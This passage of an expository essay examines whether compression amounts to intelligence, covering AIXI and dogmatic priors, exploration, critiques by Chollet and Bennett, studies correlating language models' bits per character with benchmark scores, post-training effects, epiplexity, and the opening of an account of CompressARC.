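Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence uses the same ingredients. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by 2^−K, with rewards scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, since it is the agent that maximises this sum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge this in *From AGI to ASI*. Other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments.

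### The same predictor with the opposite goal

Suppose a machine has two buttons. AIXI's predictor correctly gives the left button an expected reward of 0.9 and the right button 0.1, so AIXI presses the left button and averages 0.9. A second agent has the same predictor, but its search rule picks the action with the lowest expected reward. It would compress any given history to the same length as AIXI, but it presses the right button and averages 0.1, while an agent that tossed a coin would average 0.5.

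Leike shows that AIXI's "twin sister", the agent that minimises expected reward, has the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one problem into the other. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring agents can therefore share a predictor, so the predictor alone does not determine the score.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could fairly reply that the twin is extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal, and that reversing one sign would turn it into AIXI. The example proves that a predictor does not come with a goal, but not that a goal is hard to add. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates prediction from goals more generally, by combining a universal predictor with many different utility functions instead of a sum of rewards. An optimal policy exists for each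 function that meets a continuity condition, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on utility.

In theory, an agent may need little besides a predictor. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that applies universal induction to its own past rewards to predict how much reward will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and it does not model its environment or search through futures. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as showing that the predictor could account for most of what AIXI can do. AIQI still needs a reward and a rule for choosing the largest prediction. It also needs to choose at random some of the time, for a reason that is a more serious problem for the sufficiency claim than the twin is.

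### Why an agent depends on its universal computer

Program lengths, and therefore the weights in the universal prior, depend on which universal computer runs the programs. This choice hardly matters for a predictor, because switching computers lengthens any code by at most the length of a translator and raises Solomonoff's bound on errors by only a fixed amount. Results of this kind are called invariance theorems. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem holds for AIXI.

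One of their examples makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent will live for 1,000 steps and has two actions at each. The example uses a universal computer on which every program must begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits. At each step, the next of these bits determines whether the computer swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All settings of the bits have equal weight, so either action is equally likely to get through, whatever the agent does. The predictor therefore gives the same forecast for every action, and every policy is optimal. This computer is plainly artificial. It has no programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than 1,000 steps.

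The other example, the "dogmatic prior", is harder to dismiss. Start with any computable policy, however bad, such as always pressing the right-hand button. Then build a predictor from two parts:

- An ordinary universal predictor, with a weight of 5%.
- A copy of it, with a weight of 95%, in which everything is the same as long as the agent follows the policy, but the first departure brings a reward of zero for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".

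Both parts predict a reward of 0.1 for pressing the right button. The expected reward for pressing the left button is at most 0.05, because the 95% part predicts no reward and the 5% part can predict at most the maximum reward of 1. The agent therefore presses the right button and receives about 0.1. Both parts predicted this equally well, so their weights stay at 95% and 5%, and the agent faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing the left button once would refute the 95% part, but the agent never does. It can depart from the policy only if the expected reward for following it falls to 0.05 or below.

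The bad predictor compresses the data the agent actually sees just as well as the ordinary predictor does. Its two parts assign the same probabilities to everything that happens while the agent follows the policy, so it gives each observation exactly the same probability as the ordinary predictor. Even on data from other sequences of actions, it would need at most log2 20, or about 4.3, extra bits in total. The two predictors differ only in what they predict would follow from actions the agent does not take, but because of that difference the agent loses eight-ninths of the reward it could have had.

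Leike and Hutter conclude from this that an AIXI built on one universal computer can score close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter scale built on another, and that for some choices of computer, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They also describe a game in which the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. In this game, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could alter the ranking of agents, though they found the ranking of some simple agents fairly insensitive to natural choices of machine.

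One could try to exclude contrived universal computers by allowing only natural ones, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find computers that other computers can simulate with short programs, which failed because the averaging process he used does not converge. One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement also might not exclude dogmatic priors, because the extra length of the translator in one direction depends mainly on the length of the favoured policy's description, and a policy like "always press the right button" has a short description.

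These computers were constructed deliberately, however, and an agent with a less perverse prior may do well. Genewein and colleagues think the choice of computer could matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. If the data include other agents pressing the left button, the agent has evidence about that button without pressing it. This should help wherever someone has already tried the alternatives and recorded the results.

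### Exploration

The dogmatic agent does not explore, which would mean taking some actions partly to find out what they do. AIXI does explore when its predictor assigns enough expected value to the information, but it stops once it is sufficiently certain, and it may be wrong. Its estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the truth, but its estimates for policies it does not follow may not. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why it may not.

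An agent's choices determine what data it gets, so an error can persist by preventing the observation that would correct it. A compressor working on a fixed file does not have this problem, because its predictions do not affect what comes next in the file. Any error that matters to its score will eventually show up as extra bits. This is one reason why good prediction does not guarantee good planning, as some experiments on learned world models also show.

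The simplest repair is to act at random now and then. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI, which does this at a fixed rate, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward, given suitable settings. If an agent has learned the rewards of two buttons but chooses at random on 10% of presses, it presses the wrong button 5% of the time and averages 0.86 instead of 0.9. No agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, as AIXI does, is guaranteed to come within less than 1/4 of the best achievable reward in every computable environment.

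Kim and Lee's proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses include the correct probabilities for its own future rewards. This condition is circular, because those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on its hypotheses. Theorists can satisfy it with an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

Leike favours Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In the example above, about one draw in twenty would select the ordinary predictor, which could lead the agent to press the left button. The hypothesis of hell would then lose all its weight. Leike proved that the expected reward of an agent using this method converges to the best available. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's average loss per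 step shrinks towards zero.

Without that assumption, exploration may be fatal. Some untried actions lead to disaster, and an agent that follows a safe routine cannot tell a false threat from a true one unless it tests the threat or gets evidence from elsewhere. Leike and Hutter discuss an earlier fix, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, whose average shortfall goes to zero whatever universal computer it uses. But to achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that, according to its own predictor, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

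How much an agent should explore therefore depends on how much loss it can tolerate, and no code length contains that information. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence, because it applies even to a predictor with unlimited computing power and a sensible goal.

### Does compression discard what the future needs?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that compression can get in the way of intelligence. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest policy that would have maximized past reward, such as the number of sweets received. This child would have had no use for most games or lessons and would cope badly with adult life. Chollet thinks preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping things that have not been useful so far, which conflicts with making a policy as short as possible.

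Chollet made the point more broadly on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *François Chollet*, when asked about the Hutter Prize. He said he used to believe that cognition is compression, but now regards compression as only one of its tools. His example was an investor who compresses twenty years of share prices into the best trading strategy for that period. That strategy might be to buy Apple and later switch to Tesla, which is poor guidance for the next twenty years. A sensible investor holds a varied portfolio, including shares that have not done well.

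Chollet turns the idea into a formula. Let T be the shortest program that performs optimally on the situations met in training, and S the shortest program that performs well enough in the later test. If H(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T, then

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S).

For example, if S is 1,000 bits long and turning T into S takes a 300-bit program, the difficulty is 0.3. If T already performs well enough on the test, Chollet counts the difficulty as zero. His measure of intelligence multiplies a system's skill at each task by this difficulty and divides the result by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, so tasks of zero difficulty add nothing to the score.

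Chollet concludes that a system which only finds the simplest program consistent with its data can succeed only at tasks with no generalisation difficulty, but this follows directly from how he defines difficulty. Suppose a learner finds a short rule for spotting spam from about 1,500 emails and then applies it correctly to a million new ones. Most people would call that generalisation, and the Occam bound explains why it works, yet Chollet's formula gives the task a difficulty of zero. The two results are compatible because the Occam bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, while Chollet's formula concerns new cases that require something the old ones did not.

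He also gives a small example of a short rule failing. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if x is greater than 0". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

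The example shows that the shortest rule can do worse than a longer one, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. For these two points, copying the nearest label is the same as using the rule "true if x is greater than −0.3", because −0.3 is halfway between them. Chollet chose a third point between the two thresholds and gave it the label that the longer program predicts. With the opposite label, the short rule would have been correct and the longer program wrong.

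There are two better replies to Chollet. The first is that Solomonoff's method averages over all the hypotheses that fit the data, rather than picking the shortest. Suppose the rule with a threshold of 0 takes 10 bits, the rule with a threshold of −0.3 takes 14, and there are no others. Their weights are then 16 to 1, so the mixture gives the label "true" a probability of 1/17 at −0.1. The mixture would probably have guessed wrong as well. But its log loss on that point is only about 4 bits, and it then drops the refuted rule and relies entirely on the other one. Similarly, an investor who disliked risk and kept considering many hypotheses about the market would have good reason to diversify.

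Choosing one short hypothesis is different from weighing them all. Vitányi and Li describe a source that has produced only zeros. The MDL principle selects the hypothesis that it always produces zeros, while Bayes's rule, with suitable prior probabilities, selects the hypothesis that zeros and ones are equally likely. After ten zeros, that would require prior odds of more than 1,024 to 1 in favour of equal likelihood, which might be reasonable for a newly minted coin. Chollet's objection works well against a learner that keeps only the shortest hypothesis.

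The other reply is that compressing a policy is different from compressing experience. The shortest policy for obtaining sweets can leave out everything the child heard at school, but a lossless compressor of the child's whole experience must be able to reproduce every lesson, including those that never led to a reward. Chollet's paper refers specifically to policy compression, so his argument is much weaker when he extends it to the Hutter Prize, which also tests lossless compression.

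His objection still holds for agents with limited memory, which includes all real ones. They cannot keep every hypothesis or observation, so they use lossy compression and have to decide what to discard before they know what they will need. An agent that keeps only what has been useful so far will be unprepared when circumstances change. Curiosity and play make sense as a defence against this. But the objection is no reason to think compression is a mistake in general, since an agent that stores its experience more compactly can keep more of it.

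### Short rules and permissive rules

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, goes further than Chollet and denies that simplicity makes a hypothesis generalise. He argues that a learner should choose the "weakest" hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that rules out the least beyond what the data require.

In Bennett's formal system, a vocabulary is a set of basic facts, and a statement is a collection of those facts that can all be true together. A statement's length is the number of facts in it. Its weakness is the number of statements that contain it, which is the number of ways to add detail without contradicting it. Suppose the vocabulary includes the facts "it is a mammal" and "it is a spaniel". Each is a statement of length one, but the first is much weaker because it is compatible with many more details. If the vocabulary had no word for mammals, saying the same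 thing might take several facts, such as "it has hair" and "it produces milk". That statement would be longer but would rule out no more.

The length of a hypothesis depends on the vocabulary used to express it. Bennett proves that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, each hypothesis has an equivalent that is one fact long, so all hypotheses are equally simple and simplicity cannot guide the choice between them. Bennett cites the problem that Leike and Hutter found with universal computers as a starting point, and this result extends it.

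Bennett proved in earlier work that choosing the weakest correct hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising, and that choosing the shortest is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In experiments, weak hypotheses generalised at a rate 110% to 500% higher than short ones. Bennett argues that simple theories usually succeed because short hypotheses tend to be weak. On this account, real systems have limited vocabularies, and processes such as natural selection favour versatile vocabularies, in which widely applicable ideas have short names.

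The proof assumes that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. Bennett defends this on the grounds that the environment itself favors no goal over another. But the tasks that people and animals face are a tiny and unusual selection from all possible tasks, and a learner could gain a lot from knowing which kinds are common. The universal prior instead assumes that simpler environments are more likely, which gives short hypotheses an advantage. Neither proof can show which assumption fits the actual world. Weakness also has some of the same problem as length, because it has to be counted within a particular vocabulary.

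Bennett's results agree with the Occam bound in one respect, since the bound depends on the number of rules on the list, not on their length. Shortness is one reason to trust a hypothesis, and there may be better reasons.

### What a short description captures

Even a description that is both short and accurate may be about the wrong thing. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares two ways of compressing the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler found three laws that describe how planets move. A stenographer could instead make the records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand. The stenographer has found regularities in the notation, which would help to shorten other books written in the same style but would not help anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

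Queloz and Beckmann are broadly sympathetic to the link between compression and intelligence, but they reject the claim that understanding is simply compression. For them, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other, which makes prediction and therefore compression possible. But they write that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". The same records can be shortened by someone who has grasped the motion of the planets or by someone who has noticed which words the author repeats.

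A defender of compression can answer that the best possible compressor would need both shorthand and astronomy. Suppose each of Brahe's entries takes 200 bits of wording and 30 bits of numbers, and that shorthand saves 180 bits of the wording while Kepler's laws save 20 bits of the numbers. Once shorthand has shortened the wording, making the record much shorter requires predicting the numbers, which takes knowledge of astronomy. This is a good defence of the ideal case, but an ordinary compression score is still hard to interpret, because the stenographer saves nine times as many bits as Kepler without learning anything about the planets.

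Queloz and Beckmann also separate the data that a model has already seen from the data it will meet later. Ideally, a learner would minimise

L(future data | M) + λL(M),

which is the length of a two-part code for the future data, with λ setting how much the simplicity of the model M counts. The future data are not available, so the learner has to use past data and hope that the same model suits both. When it doesn't, Queloz and Beckmann recommend raising λ, because a simpler model is less likely to mistake accidents for patterns. Chollet's advice is almost the reverse, to keep more than the past seems to justify. Each is right about a different kind of failure. Simplicity helps when the past was noisy, and spare knowledge helps when the future is new.

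Queloz and Beckmann add that people have further reasons to want short models. An expert has to show others that they understand a subject, and a teacher has to pass it on within a reasonable time, so both benefit from a few clear principles. A system trained only to predict has no such needs, so it can end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. They place many deep learning systems in this category. For language models, they think the important question is whether the compression comes from patterns in the world that the text describes or only from patterns in the words. Two models with the same bits per character could differ in this respect, and one might be much better at answering a question that nobody has written about.

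## How closely compression tracks ability across language models

Researchers can test the link between compression and ability directly in language models, because they can measure both in the same model. If better compression goes along with greater intelligence, models that need fewer bits to encode a text should also score higher on tests. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that they do, and that the relationship was close to a straight line across 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. Later work has found cases where one improves while the other gets worse. The most important case is the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, which makes it worse at compressing ordinary text.

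### The study that found a straight line

Huang and colleagues collected at least about 100 million characters each of web pages, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers. They calculated how many bits per character (BPC) each model needed to compress each kind of text, then compared this with the model's average score on benchmarks in the same area. They paired web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, code with programming tasks, and mathematics papers with problems from school arithmetic to competition questions.

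Huang and colleagues needed text newer than the models, because a model can compress text from its training data partly from memory. They used text from June to October 2023, the latest they could get. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured this effect by testing 14 models on text from every month between 2017 and late 2023. The first LLaMA models, whose training data mostly ends in 2020, were much worse at compressing BBC news from after that date. Llama 2's compression stayed steady until its own cutoff in September 2022 and then got worse too.

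The Pearson correlation between bits per character (BPC) and average benchmark score was −0.93 over all three areas together, and about −0.94 for knowledge, −0.94 for code and −0.95 for mathematics. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear trend, and −1 means that every point on the graph lies on a falling straight line. For example, Llama-1-7b compressed web pages to 0.629 bits per character and averaged 49.4% on the knowledge benchmarks, while Llama-2-70b compressed them to 0.527 and averaged 63.1%.

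The straight line's prediction of a model's overall average was typically off by about 3 points, and rewording a prompt can change a score by that much. Even single benchmarks, which are usually noisy, had correlations between −0.88 and −0.95. Earlier studies had found similar patterns, but mostly among versions of one model or one family. These 31 models came from many organisations and differed in size, architecture, training data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), so the result is less likely to be specific to one design.

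### What the design leaves out

Huang and colleagues describe the linear relationship as a "universal principle", but they tested only base models, which are trained only to predict text. They excluded models fine-tuned for conversation on the grounds that these no longer predict arbitrary text. That is sensible for a study of compression, but it means the correlation was not tested on the assistants most people use.

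They also gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens. A model given more of the preceding text usually compresses better, and since the benchmark questions were short, a longer window would have improved the BPC without helping on the tests. The study therefore didn't test whether compression tracks ability on work that depends on long documents or long sequences of actions.

The correlation depended heavily on the choice of text. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with BPC on web pages, or knowledge scores with BPC on code. The match between text and test can matter even within one area. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark based largely on exams and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.89 with BPC on web pages and −0.93 with BPC on textbooks. So a model that compresses one kind of text well tends to do well on questions about that subject. This is a narrower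 finding than the title *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* suggests, since general intelligence should not need a different measure for each subject.

Huang and colleagues use average benchmark scores to represent intelligence, citing Hutter's goal-based definition as justification. But a benchmark question is a very small environment. The model gets a prompt, produces an answer and stops. It doesn't have to explore, recover from a mistake or deal with the results of an earlier choice, which are the abilities a universal predictor can lack.

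Finally, Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models from Alibaba out of the correlation for mathematics because the models may have been trained on questions from two of the benchmarks. They checked for this by looking at the least likely fifth of the tokens in each question. If even those tokens are fairly predictable to a model, the question was probably in its training data. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores with Qwen included gives −0.89 instead of −0.95.

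Qwen-72b compressed mathematics papers almost exactly as well as Llemma-34b (0.415 and 0.416 bits per character), yet averaged 58.1% on the mathematics benchmarks to Llemma's 42.3%. Leaving Qwen out was right if it had seen the answers, but a similar mismatch appeared in programming among models that were kept in. Jamba-52b compressed Python better than Deepseek-coder-6.7b (0.244 bits per character to 0.262) but scored 35.1% to the smaller model's 46.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Deepseek coding models had trained on private data resembling the tests, though they had no reliable way to check. Practice on a particular kind of task can evidently raise a score by ten points or more without a matching improvement in compression, whether or not we consider that practice cheating.

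### A curve for code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming part of the study with several newer coding models. They saw no clear correlation on the same kind of Python benchmarks. They attributed this to two problems: completing short Python functions is only a small part of programming, and base models often fail a test because of how they format an answer.

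To deal with the first problem, they assembled a broader set of benchmarks in several programming languages, covering writing, repairing and explaining code and predicting what it will do. They measured BPC on 17 million characters of code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended.

For the second problem, they used a short period of extra training that they call format annealing. It uses 4,995 examples built from the sort of material the models had already seen, rewritten in the format of the tests, and it stops once almost every response contains code that the test program can extract. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark before this training and one afterwards. So little training is unlikely to have changed the model's underlying knowledge of code much, so much of what the benchmark had been measuring was whether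 the model could give its answers in the required format.

After these changes, BPC again showed a strong correlation (−0.956), but with the logarithm of the score. In such a relationship, each equal reduction in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if saving 0.1 bits per character raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, saving another 0.1 would raise it to 40%. The curve looks nearly straight over a narrow range of good models, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result.

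The case for the curve is reasonable but not conclusive. Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but an error in the logarithm of a score is probably not comparable with an error in the score itself. The curve also can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score more than 100%. The fit was clearly worse for single tasks, especially code repair, and for SQL, a language for querying databases. On one multilingual benchmark, OpenCoder-1.5B scored clearly higher than the larger OpenCoder-8B, entirely because of its results in C and C++. The paper concludes that BPC is promising as a measure of coding ability that needs few resources, but isn't yet accurate enough to replace the tests.

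### Better assistants, worse compressors

Developers usually post-train a base model before releasing it as a finished product, using examples of good answers, human preferences and rewards for completing tasks. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025), a study of 56 open models including the Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 series, compared models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models worse at predicting plain text, and the decline was larger in newer models, which go through more elaborate post-training.

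Information capacity is roughly the number of bits a model saves per token divided by the logarithm of the computation it uses per token. It depends mostly on how much text the tokenizer fits into each token (the correlation is above 0.98), so it isn't a good way to compare the intelligence of different model families. But a model normally keeps its tokenizer and architecture through post-training, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons of the same model before and after post-training.

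The base version of Seed-OSS-36B has an information capacity of 0.176, and the post-trained version 0.160. Solving the formula for bits per token gives about 2.6 for the base model and 3.2 for the post-trained model on the researchers' mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, so the post-trained model's compressed files would be more than a fifth larger.

Post-training improves a model's ability to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, but makes it worse at compressing text. Developers spend a great deal of money on this training and accept the worse compression as a side effect. Post-training makes models more intelligent on the goal-based definition, but would make them less intelligent if intelligence were the same thing as compressing text.

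Post-training shifts a model's predictions from what might come next on a web page towards what a helpful assistant would write. The model then compresses web pages worse but probably compresses helpful answers better, which is a good defence of the view that intelligence is compression. But somebody has to decide which answers are helpful before we can measure the right code length, so the goal comes from that decision and not from code length alone.

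Another answer is that the ability was already in the base model, and post-training only brings it out. Huang and colleagues take this view, and Yuan and colleagues agree that a base model's prediction loss still reliably predicts how well its post-trained version will perform. Format annealing shows that a little training can reveal ability the model already had. It is less clear how much of post-training works this way. Post-training with task rewards can go on for a long time, and the more of a model's skill it creates from scratch, the less well the base model's BPC will predict the post-trained model's performance.

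This is harder to settle because developers have not released the base versions of some models. Yuan and colleagues therefore could not accurately measure OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 or some of the Qwen3 models.

### Ranking answers and assigning probabilities

Compression and test scores can also diverge for a mathematical reason. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, while code length depends on how high that probability is.

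Suppose a question has two options. Model A gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. Model B gives the right option 0.2 and the wrong one 0.3. Model A needs 5.6 bits to encode the right answer and model B needs only 2.3, so B compresses it much better. But A picks the right option and B picks the wrong one. Similarly, if a change to a model halves the probability of every option, each option takes one more bit to encode, but the model's choice stays the same.

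Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied how much this matters by damaging models. "Compression" here means shrinking a model by replacing its tables of weights with smaller approximations, so that it takes fewer resources to run. Xu shrank Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of many sizes by varying amounts and checked how closely each shrunken model's accuracy followed its perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing code length. A model that needs b bits per token has a perplexity of 2^b.

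The correlation varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.77 for HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, and 0.75 for PIQA, a test of physical common sense. For two sets of science questions it was 0.68 and 0.62. It fell to 0.45 for WinoGrande and 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Xu gives three reasons for these differences. First, in HellaSwag the model's score for each option is the total probability of a whole sentence, which is close to what perplexity measures, whereas in BoolQ the score depends on one token. Second, the designers of WinoGrande removed questions that a model could answer from surface patterns in the wording, and such patterns help with compression. Third, in a test of facts or logic, the right and wrong answers may be equally fluent, as "yes" and "no" are.

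These numbers are compatible with the correlation of −0.88 that Huang and colleagues found for HellaSwag, and with the stronger correlations they found elsewhere. Shrinking a model damages it in an unusual way, and intact models that differ in size and training may improve at fluency and facts together. But the results show that the same change in bits can come with different changes in the number of right answers.

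### Learnable structure and noise

A further difficulty is that much of the information in any text is unpredictable. No amount of intelligence would let a reader guess a stranger's telephone number or exactly how a novelist will end a sentence. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) prove that a model whose training loss falls below the entropy of the text will generalise worse than one whose loss stops at that limit, because it can only go lower by memorising accidental details of the training text.

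Huang and colleagues had all their models compress the same text, so its unpredictable part, the noise, added the same amount to every score and did not directly distort the comparison. Noise becomes a problem when we want to measure how much a model has learned from its data. Two models trained on different texts might reach the same loss, one because its text was simple and the other because it learned a great deal about a complicated text.

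Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate the two quantities. They start from the two-part code and add a limit on computing time. Let P* be the program that gives the smallest total length for the data X while running within a time limit T. Then

epiplexity S_T(X) = the length of P* in bits

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = the expected value of log2(1/P*(X))

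Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can extract from the data, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every string as equally likely predicts it as well as any program could. The string 010101… has almost no entropy or epiplexity.

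The output of a good pseudorandom generator counts as noise because of the time limit, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues prove that it has nearly maximum entropy and almost no structure for an observer with limited computing time.

Nobody can search through all programs to find P*, so the paper estimates its length from the training of a neural network. The simpler of its two methods uses the loss curve. At each step, it takes the number of bits the network needs for the next batch of data and subtracts the number the finished network would need, then it adds up these differences. If the losses in four steps are 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits and the finished network needs 4 each time, the estimate is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 bits. The estimate is zero on random data, where the loss never falls, and small on trivial data, where the loss falls at once. It is large when the network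 keeps improving for a long time.

This method is a heuristic. Its estimates are typically several times larger than those from the more rigorous method, which trains a student network on data from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to transmit that data. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure.

Finzi and colleagues first tested epiplexity on cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from its starting state. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, which the models learned quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, because its result looks random to anyone who can't run the whole calculation. On rule 54 they improved slowly for a long time, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so the length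 of the rule that generates the data is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it.

An experiment with chess bears more directly on compression and ability. The researchers trained models on a large collection of games recorded in two ways, one with the moves followed by the final board position and the other with the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the final position from the moves is straightforward and the reverse is hard. The models trained on the position-first version ended up with a higher loss, which means they compressed the data less well, but their estimated epiplexity was higher.

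The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. Both did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. But the models that had seen the position first, which had compressed the same games less well, were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues think that the harder ordering forced these models to learn more about the state of the board, and that this knowledge transferred.

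The measure may also help explain why training on text produces more general ability than training on images. In samples of web text, chess games and small pictures, the text had the most epiplexity and the pictures the least, even though the pictures contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random, mostly the exact values of individual pixels. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total even for text, so a difference in total code length can come mostly from noise.

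Epiplexity is not a measure of intelligence either. Finzi and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, and a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant. Lower epiplexity can also be a sign of better understanding. In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers let some models work through the intermediate steps instead of jumping straight to the result. With enough computing power, these models suddenly did much better and their epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the simple underlying rule and no longer needed many approximate ones.

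### A different meaning of compression

Some papers that seem to address this question measure something other than how well a model encodes text in fewer bits. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses "compression" to describe the geometry of a model's internal representations. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Compression in this sense is high when the points for many words take up little volume.

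Zang and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that this measure correlated strongly with the models' size (rank correlation 0.935) but poorly with their ability (0.445). The correlation with ability was poor because the volume depends on the logarithm of the spread in each direction. A direction in which the points hardly vary makes the volume tiny, so directions that contain little except noise can dominate the result. Three corrected versions, which account for how unevenly the cloud is stretched, had correlations with ability above 0.9.

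The 0.445 doesn't count against Huang and colleagues, nor do the corrected figures support them, because a model could pack its representations into a small volume and still predict text badly. The work behind these figures belongs with research on dimensionality, and is a warning that a representation can look compact for uninteresting reasons.

### Why the correlation exists

Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Something similar could be true of BPC and test scores. Larger models trained on more data compress better and also tend to do better on tests.

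In measurements by Yuan and colleagues, language models compressed text better when they were larger or had trained on more tokens. On their mixed text, the smallest Qwen3 base model needed 3.59 bits per token, and one with about 23 times as many parameters needed 2.75. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, improved from 3.29 bits per token to 2.74 as its training grew from half a trillion tokens to three trillion.

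The scores published by Huang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether compression still tracks ability among models of similar size. Among the seven general models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, the correlation between bits per character on web pages and knowledge scores is about −0.8. Among the six with roughly 50 to 70 billion, it is only about −0.3. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the scores of the six large models all lie within about 2 points of each other, so noise could easily hide a real relationship. But much of the straight-line relationship across all the models comes from comparing small models with large ones.

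The analogy with shoes is also misleading in one respect. Developers train base models by reducing their code length, whereas children don't learn to read by growing larger feet. A base model therefore learns everything it can do while becoming a better compressor. It remains unclear whether its abilities depend on the compression itself, or whether the same data and computing power would produce similar abilities under some other training objective.

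Answering that takes experiments that change one thing and leave the rest alone, rather than correlations between finished models. Two of the results above come close to this. Post-training makes a given model more useful but worse at compressing ordinary text. Reordering the chess games keeps the information the same, yet models learn more about the board from the ordering they compress less well. Neither result suggests that a model could become capable without learning to predict, since every model involved had first learned a great deal that way. But they do mean that someone choosing between two training methods can't simply pick the one with the lower BPC.

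## Experiments on learned models that solve puzzles and plan

One way to test whether compression itself produces ability is to train a system only to compress and then see what it can do. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu did this with visual puzzles in 2025. Their result is probably the strongest experimental evidence that finding short descriptions can produce intelligent behaviour. Other researchers have tested the models that agents use for planning and often found that better prediction did not lead to better action.

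### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, in the same paper as his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets one more input grid and has two attempts to produce its output grid with every cell correct.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, describe CompressARC, a system that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It treats the puzzle as a single record with a gap where the missing grid belongs. Many programs could print this record with the gap filled. If the rule is to move every object one cell to the right, a program that contains the rule can apply it once more with almost no extra instructions, but filling the gap in any other way takes more. The shortest program should therefore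 print the correct answer.

Checking every possible program would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only programs that work like this:

1. The program generates a block of random numbers, z.
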